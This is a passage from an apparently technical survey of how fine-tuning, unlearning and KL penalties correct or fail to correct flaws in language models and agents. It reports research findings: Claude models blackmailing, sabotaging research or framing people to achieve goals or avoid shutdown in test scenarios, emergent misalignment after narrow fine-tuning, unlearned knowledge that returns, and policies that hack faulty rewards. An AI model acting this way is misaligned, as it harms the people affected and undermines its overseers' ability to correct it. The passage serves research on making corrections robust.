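The original model's activations give some warning of where fine-tuning will change its behavior. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, collected 822 chatbot prompts to which a model could plausibly give an evil answer. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's middle-layer activations on these prompts and on the harmful training data. They measured each prompt's distance from the training data as the angle between its activations and the training data's average activations. This is a distance between prompts within one model, whereas the representation distance in earlier sections compares two models on the same prompt.

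After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. For the original models' answers it was only −0.07, so prompts near the training data were not already getting noticeably more evil answers before fine-tuning.

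That correlation overstates how well the method would predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the best layer for each model, although many layers gave similar results. For the three datasets of bad advice, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for an evil answer. Open-endedness didn't explain the result for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues used a different method to predict scores for individual questions from earlier activations, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation.

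Even a rough prediction could help a developer choose reference inputs. The developer could measure KL or test behavior on prompts that are outside the scope of the correction but close to its training data, instead of sampling ordinary traffic at random. The linear example suggests that these prompts are the most exposed to unintended changes because they share more of the features that training uses.

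The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a function returned the harmful recommendation. They also changed the form of other datasets, for example by turning insecure code into requests for programming advice. The misalignment rate was 52.5% lower on average when the same content was written as code. The test questions are conversational, so conversational training data are closer to them. A correction written as short question-and-answer pairs might likewise fail to reach the same flaw in a long document or a piece of code.

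Researchers also disagree about whether the same correction to a model's activations works for different kinds of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same direction in their activations, and that developers could use this direction to control misaligned behavior. Li and colleagues confirmed this for similar kinds of data. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A correction to activations may therefore reduce the kind of misalignment that developers used to find the direction, but have no effect on another kind or make it worse.

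### Doubts about emergent misalignment

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage caused emergent misalignment, as expected. In the second stage, just 40 examples of sound advice removed most of it, and the third stage did not bring it back.

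But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the immunity disappeared and risky advice misaligned the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one around step 200 of the first stage, but behavior didn't change at that point, and later stages had many turns.

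These results undermine claims that a few good examples can permanently repair a misaligned model, and that a particular event inside the model marks the moment it goes wrong. They don't undermine the basic effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced and say they don't deny. They also give little reason to doubt the comparison between narrow and broad solutions. Both solutions learned from the same bad medical answers, so a quirk in those answers can't by itself explain why only the broad one spread.

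The size of the effect varies. The 40% rate comes from one model, one dataset and one set of questions. Kaczér and colleagues found that training without a safeguard produced rates between 4.0% for insecure code and 26.3% for security advice. Developers should expect the rate to depend on features of the data, such as length and format, that have little to do with how harmful the content is.

Rao and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but it responded to harmful requests much as before. A developer who relied on such a test would have concluded that the fine-tuning had changed very little.

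### Corrections that spread too little

When the training data demonstrate good behavior, developers often have the reverse problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an agent in fictional scenarios, sometimes did serious harm to achieve its goals or avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. The main tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

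The researchers first tried the obvious correction, training on similar scenarios. They generated thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Next, they instructed the model to consider its ethical obligations while it wrote the training answers, and removed the instruction before training. The model's actions in the new answers were just as acceptable as before, but it more often explained why the alternative would be wrong. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

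The flaw was almost gone by the behavioral measure. But training on similar scenarios brought no real improvement on a separate set of automated audits of many other kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of correction is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

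A dataset that looked much less like the tests worked better. In it, a *user* asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the model answers thoughtfully. The model has no tools and no opportunity to do anything wrong itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests had, and the resulting model also did best on the audits.

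The quality of the reasoning in the training advice seems to matter at least as much as the situations it covers, including how much they differ from the tests. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no correction.

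More varied training data also helped. Most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers think this left a gap when Claude began to work as an agent. They added tool descriptions to the same kinds of harmful requests and varied the accompanying instructions. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, including them made results on the agent tests improve faster.

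The effects of training on 6,000 examples of bad advice spread widely, while those of training on 10,000 examples of good behavior hardly spread at all. One likely reason is that the good examples required little change. The original model already behaved well in 78% of test scenarios. If the same was true of the training scenarios, conditioning on good behavior would have changed the model by only −ln 0.78, or about 0.25 nats. The good examples were also the model's own acceptable answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of training causes little forgetting. It probably changed little here too, even in the parts of the flaw that the developers wanted to change. By contrast, the original model almost never gave bad medical advice, so learning to give it required a large change.

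This is a problem for anyone who wants the smallest correction. Soligo and colleagues kept the bad advice narrow by penalizing changes in the model's behavior on other subjects. If a developer had used the same penalty while training on the blackmail scenarios, with other kinds of agent work as reference inputs, it would have discouraged the improvement the audits were meant to detect. Leaving those inputs out of the reference set would remove the penalty on them, but the correction would spread to them only if the training data led the model to treat the cases alike.

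Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's alignment training still often failed to carry over well to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affected only a narrow range of contexts.

Some corrections carry over to tests they weren't developed on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a method that exploits the quirks of one test is less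 likely to do well on the others. But all ten problems already had good public tests, which a developer may not have for a newly discovered flaw.

How far a correction spreads also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. A developer who reuses correction data that worked on an earlier model therefore has to test again how far its effects spread.

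## Does the smallest change remove the flaw or hide it?

A corrected model can pass every test and still need only a little further training to return to its old behavior. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop giving dangerous dosage advice, and a customer then fine-tunes it on harmless company documents. If the dangerous advice comes back, the correction only hid the flaw. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in unlearning, where the aim is to remove something the model has learned.

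### What unlearning minimizes

Most unlearning methods train a model to minimize a sum of two terms:

forget term + λ × retain term.

The forget term pushes the model away from its old behavior on the forget set. The retain term protects its behavior on the retain set, often by penalizing changes in its outputs or activations there. Some common methods are:

- Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
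- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set like the rejected answers in DPO.
- Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set.
- SCRUB increases the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set and penalizes it on the retain set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes activations on the forget set in a random direction and penalizes changes in activations on the retain set.
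- Circuit breakers turn activations on the forget set away from their original direction, with a similar penalty on the retain set.
- Selective pruning removes neurons that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set.

The usual standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining involves chance, so the formal definition compares probabilities. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

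Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model is in R) + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure had produced the model.

The definition doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set. A model retrained without a particular photograph of a cat may still classify it correctly, because the model has seen other cats. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) therefore separate two goals in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, such as one person's data. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior, where the right comparison is a model trained without any examples of that behavior.

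Developers correcting a flaw usually have the second goal. Suppose a model learned to give dangerous advice from thousands of documents, and the developer has found only fifty of them. A model retrained without those fifty would probably still have the flaw. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a behavior, so the ideal comparison model is often unavailable.

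### Canceling instead of removing

A model with two weights shows how a correction can hide a flaw. Its output is kx₁ + mx₂, with original weights k = 1 and m = 0. The forget set has one input, (1, 1), where the output has to fall from 1 to 0. The retain set also has one input, (0, 1), where the output should stay at 0. Suppose the developer corrects the model using only the forget set, and someone later trains it on the retain set.

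| Correction | k | m | Weight distance | Forget-set output after the correction | Forget-set output after the later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove k | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel k with m | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortest change | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |

The later training returns m to 0 but can't change k, because the retained input doesn't use k. The old output therefore comes back completely if the correction canceled it, and halfway if the correction was the shortest change. A retain term would have prevented this by penalizing changes to m, but a real retain set can't cover every way some weights might cancel others.

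Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found signs of such canceling in language models. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. In most cases, unlearning strengthened the neurons that lowered the answer's probability more than it weakened the neurons that raised it.

They then trained the unlearned models further. In Llama-3.2 (3B), six existing methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions to 0%. After training on a tenth of the forget set, the models answered 18% to 68% of the *other* forgotten questions correctly. After training on ordinary instructions, they answered 14% to 33% correctly. The researchers treat 33% as chance accuracy, so the smaller recoveries may partly be lucky guesses. Their own method penalizes any strengthening of the neurons that work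 against the answer. With this method, accuracy was 14.8% after the first kind of training and 13.3% after the second, only slightly better than the best existing methods on this model.

### Forgotten examples that come back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labeled training images, and then made them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Retraining from scratch without those pictures took little enough compute to provide an exact comparison, and the retrained model recognized just under 50% of them.

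Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breakers, brought accuracy on the pictures down to about the same level. The researchers then trained all the models briefly on only the retain set. The unlearned models' accuracy jumped to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's hardly changed. The retain set therefore couldn't have taught the models to recognize those pictures, so the unlearned models must have kept the information in their weights.

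This test works only for unusual examples. A retrained model already recognizes nearly all typical airplanes, so there is little to relearn.

The methods that resisted relearning better had generally moved the weights further from the original. To test this, Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set to repair it. Another directly rewards the model for moving away from its original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

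These results are a serious objection to keeping weight distance small. A penalty such as L2-SP or elastic weight consolidation keeps the model near its original weights to protect its other abilities, but it may also preserve the flaw. Measuring the change in outputs or activations instead doesn't solve the problem, because SCRUB changes outputs and circuit breakers change activations, and both were easy to reverse.

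Small weight changes can also disappear when a developer compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work in which compression alone brought back unlearned knowledge in language models, and suggest that the weights had moved so little that rounding returned them to their old values. Compression didn't bring back unlearned knowledge in their own image classifiers.

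### How far the weights move, or which ones

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that whether a correction lasts depends on which weights it changes. Training can change a weight only if the training data activate the input that the weight multiplies. Later training on retained data should therefore leave a correction in place if it changes weights that matter for the forget set but whose inputs the retain set hardly activates. In the two-weight example, k is such a weight.

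Their Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) measures how well a correction does this. For each weight w, let x_f and x_r be the typical sizes of its input on the forget set and the retain set. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight's importance for each set is

F = |w| × x_f/x_r and R = |w| × x_r/x_f.

If D is the squared change in each weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

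Each cosine compares two patterns across all measured weights, and equals 1 if they match exactly. The score is high when the largest changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set. Computing it takes seconds or minutes and requires no further training.

The researchers tested FRAG on Llama models that had learned facts about fictional authors and then unlearned some of them. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with relearning was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for L2 distance. The more negative the correlation, the more consistently models with higher scores relearned less. Six of the models came from the team's own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which applies the same idea by setting selected weights to zero. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for L2 distance.

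The individual scores in the paper's appendix, which cover the same 24 models, reproduce the −0.10 for L2 distance but give only about −0.27 for FRAG, rather than −0.74. Rounding in the printed scores can't explain the difference. Among the three methods that change weights throughout the model, RMU also had the highest average FRAG and NPO the lowest, although RMU relearned most and NPO least. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG mainly distinguishes selective changes from diffuse ones and is much worse at ranking the diffuse ones.

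Even so, their results show that distance is not enough. The table gives figures for the smaller Llama model after it unlearned a tenth of the authors. Extraction strength is close to 1 if the model can reproduce nearly the whole forgotten answer without help, and close to 0 if it can't. The relearning test trains each model briefly on both the forget set and the retain set.

| | L2 distance from the original | Extraction strength before the test | Extraction strength after | General ability before |
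|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Selective pruning | 120 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| FRP | 111 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The model that was never trained on the forgotten authors resisted relearning best, though its weight distance from the original model was only 3.3. Selective pruning moved the weights about 37 times as far, but the pruned model resisted relearning less well. So a large weight distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for removing knowledge.

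A gentler version of FRP allows a fairer comparison with selective pruning. It moved the weights by 89 instead of 120 and left general ability almost as high, at 0.48. In the relearning test, its extraction strength rose by 0.08, compared with 0.14 for selective pruning.

Random noise can also move a model's weights a long way without making it forget much. Chen and colleagues added enough noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to move its weights by 404, nearly as far as FRP did. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

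On that model, FRP removed nearly as much general knowledge as hazardous knowledge. It lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 42.9%, and further training on retained data didn't raise it. But accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered from 47.9% to 55.2% after further training.

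With enough training on the forgotten data, any model will relearn it. After ten passes through the data in the fictional-author experiment, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.82 for NPO and 0.75 for FRP. Even the model that had never seen those authors reached 0.37. Relearning tests therefore measure how quickly knowledge returns, and their results mean little unless they are compared with those of a model that never had the knowledge.

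*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about activations. Unlearning that changes the main directions in a model's activations is easy to reverse, because those directions capture what many inputs have in common and further training restores them. Changes in minor directions last longer.

### Copying the outputs into new weights

Another approach is to keep the corrected model's behavior and discard its weights. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to test whether matching a clean model's outputs is enough to remove an ability.

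The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the clean model, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the clean model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended with a KL divergence from the clean model close to zero. But when the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster. The other learned it at about the same rate as the clean model. A similar experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

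This is strong evidence against using KL to judge whether an ability is gone. The two students gave almost the same outputs, so their KL from the original was almost the same, but only one had lost its head start in Korean.

Developers usually have no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. The unlearning method, MaxEnt, raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, roughly the loss from guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The unlearned model still relearned Korean quickly, but a student that started from random weights and copied its outputs relearned much more slowly. The teacher's outputs on Korean text were nearly uniform, so the student could learn almost nothing from them.

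By its behavior, the student is as small a correction as the unlearned model it copies. By its weights, it is an entirely new model, and training it costs about as much as training the original. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

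Setting α to 0 changes nothing, while setting both α and β to 1 starts the student from random weights. A larger α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

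Those results come from models with 100 and 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. UNDO slowed relearning, but accuracy on MMLU was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With stronger damage (an α of 0.6), MMLU accuracy after repair was 25%, the same as random guessing, compared with 55% for the original model.

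The researchers had repaired this model with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used, and they expect large developers to do better. That is plausible, but thorough removal may then require a substantial part of the original training budget. Developers who already plan to distill a model into a cheaper one need much less extra training, since they can unlearn the unwanted ability before distilling.

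### Looking for what is left

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge directly. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) did this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. The researchers made two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis, so deleting that axis would remove both. They froze the compression step and trained the network to stop reconstructing B.

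The network's output for B then scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs with B from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised the score to 0.815. The bias had been keeping the signal below the threshold at which the output switches on. Recovery was only partial, since the restored network detected 35.5% of the inputs with B when false alarms were limited to about 1%.

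Next, they allowed the compression step to change and trained the network only on its other 15 outputs. The size of B's contribution to the four numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, because B had been interfering with the features the network still had to reconstruct. Training on retained tasks can therefore weaken hidden information, although in the experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues it brought hidden information back.

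B still wasn't completely gone. A *probe* is a separate classifier used to detect a feature in a network's activations. A linear probe scored 0.508, but a more flexible one scored 0.718. A probe that doesn't detect a feature may just be too simple. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

In tests, ordinary image classifiers also retained a lot of hidden information after unlearning. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), many methods reduced accuracy on a forgotten class to nearly zero, but a linear probe could still identify the class. Jang (2026) tested 12 methods in *Suppression or Deletion* and found that most left the class's features largely intact.

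But a probe can succeed even when unlearning has worked. A classifier that has never seen an airplane might still represent airplanes differently from cats, because it has learned about wings and sky from pictures of birds. As with relearning, the result is most informative when compared with the same test on a retrained model.

### When hiding is enough

Hiding a flaw may be enough if the developer runs the model on its own servers and nobody will train it further. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) recommends its method only for such cases. The method makes a model forget almost everything outside a chosen subject, but a small amount of harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers to about 40%. The developer would still need to test unusual prompts, because users can sometimes bring out hidden abilities with them.

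Completely removing a flaw would, in many cases, also remove something useful. A model has to know which doses are dangerous to warn people about them, so correcting its dosage advice should change how it uses that knowledge. Sycophancy is similar, since a model that recognizes flattery can help someone edit it out of a letter. In these cases, a correction that leaves most of the model's internal workings alone may be what the developer wants, as long as it survives later training.

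Removal matters much more if the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. The developer then can't control how the model is changed, and a customer might bring the flaw back by accident. The case for removal is clearest for hazardous knowledge that the model doesn't need. The standard is stricter still if someone has a legal right to have their data deleted, because the developer has to remove the data's influence even if the model never repeats the data.

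Developers can also undo a correction by training their own models further, as happened when Soligo and colleagues removed their KL penalty. A developer who relies on hiding a flaw should test for it again after every later round of training, even if the training is unrelated to it.

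## Does staying close to the original protect against a faulty reward?

Besides preserving good behavior, the KL penalty in RLHF is also meant to limit the harm from errors in the reward model. A reward model only approximates what people want, and its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike its training examples. Training favors whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Lambert describes over-optimized models that write nonsense. The penalty is supposed to keep training near the original model's answers, where the scores are more reliable.

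The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training, and the *true reward* is the one developers care about. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

### How the true reward rises and falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. As optimization continued, the true reward, meaning the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, rose at first and then fell.

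They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π₀), the gain in true reward closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the penalty strength. The curves imply that best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and that reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

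Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given KL, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the measured and the real improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

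Stopping early can still be very useful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be more cautious, training without the penalty worked better. Dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

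More recent work explains the square root and also accounts for the amount of preference data. Suppose the true rewards of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(λr), where r is its true reward, and then rescaling raises the average reward with the least KL divergence from the original model for a given gain. The average rises by λσ² and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2 nats, so the gain is σ√(2KL). Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence, even when the training reward matches the true reward.

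Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original can't raise this limit. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises that point by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

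They tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve proportional to √(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the advice about KL limits still needs testing in training.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

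Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall after large changes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a policy can exploit a faulty reward with hardly any KL at all. (A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its output probabilities.)

The argument concerns errors with *heavy tails*, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. For some high threshold t, training raises the combined probability of answers whose error exceeds t to 10/t and makes all other answers slightly less likely. The table compares the resulting KL with the KL for a light-tailed error, whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t).

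| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the average error rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one. The KL is approximately

(10/t) × ln( (10/t) / P(error > t) ).

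With a light tail, the logarithm grows as fast as t, so the KL stays near 10. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL as small as we like.

The true reward barely changes. In the second row, 99.9% of answers come from almost the same distribution as before. A developer who saw the measured reward rise by 15 with a change of only 0.02 nats might think the correction was remarkably efficient, even though the flaw would be almost as common as before. Pinsker's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to scores with a fixed range. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a fixed range, so it can't fail in this way.

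The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove the more hopeful result that weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit.

That result seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the answer. For example, suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on ordinary answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, nearly all the highest-scoring answers will be ordinary ones with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings the average quality to about 1 and no further. (The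 paper gives a limit of 0, but the formula gives 1.)

To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for sampled text mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. This makes the failure look unlikely for those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and other rewards may behave differently. For instance, a stock-trading agent's reward might be its profits, and financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

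### Penalizing probability ratios

Another divergence, χ² (chi-squared), reacts much more strongly to rare answers that become common. It averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1, over answers drawn from π.

In the second row of the table, the heavy-tailed answers become a billion times as likely. They add only about 0.02 to the KL but a million to χ². If the reward has a finite standard deviation under the original model, its average can't rise by more than that standard deviation times √χ². A small χ² therefore rules out the enormous gains in the table.

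In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove related limits for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). In their experiments, penalties based on these divergences kept the proxy and true rewards better aligned than a KL penalty did.

### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

An agent's actions affect the situations it faces later, so small changes in its choices can add up. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 moves, and one wrong turn leads down a ramp it can't climb. The original robot takes that turn with probability 0.0001 per move, and the new one with probability 0.003. The average KL per move is only about 0.002 nats, but the share of time spent stuck at the bottom rises from about 5% to 68%.

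*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy's insulin doses were usually only slightly smaller than the original policy's, but over time its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

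They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of the original policy. If the correlation is r, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ),

where χ² compares occupancy measures and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the original policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain came with a χ² of 4, the bound would be −0.25, and the true reward might have fallen.

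Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the original policy's states and actions from the new one's, and use its output to estimate the divergence. They tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed. Without a penalty for diverging from the original policy, self-driving cars learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up the highway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

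The table shows median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the scales differ between columns.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
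| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, only penalties on occupancy clearly improved on the original policy; penalties on actions did not. Switching from actions to occupancy usually mattered more than switching from KL to χ². A variant that compared only states did better with KL than with χ² in the pandemic simulation. The comparison makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because it uses the best penalty strengths, and finding those requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

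In a fifth test, on RLHF, the original language model scored 16.37. Training with a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Comparing occupancy measures instead of token probabilities made no difference in this test. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that both comparisons give the same KL for a chatbot writing a single answer, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. This no longer holds for an agent whose tools or users can respond unpredictably, so a developer correcting such an agent should check the state of the files and accounts it leaves behind, as well as how its choices have changed.

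A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and reports better worst-case results than the occupancy penalty.

### When no penalty strength works

All these methods assume that some penalty strength stops the exploit and still allows the improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested that assumption with three policies. The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the environment and then stopped learning. The exploiting policy trained on the faulty reward, and the desired policy trained on the true reward.

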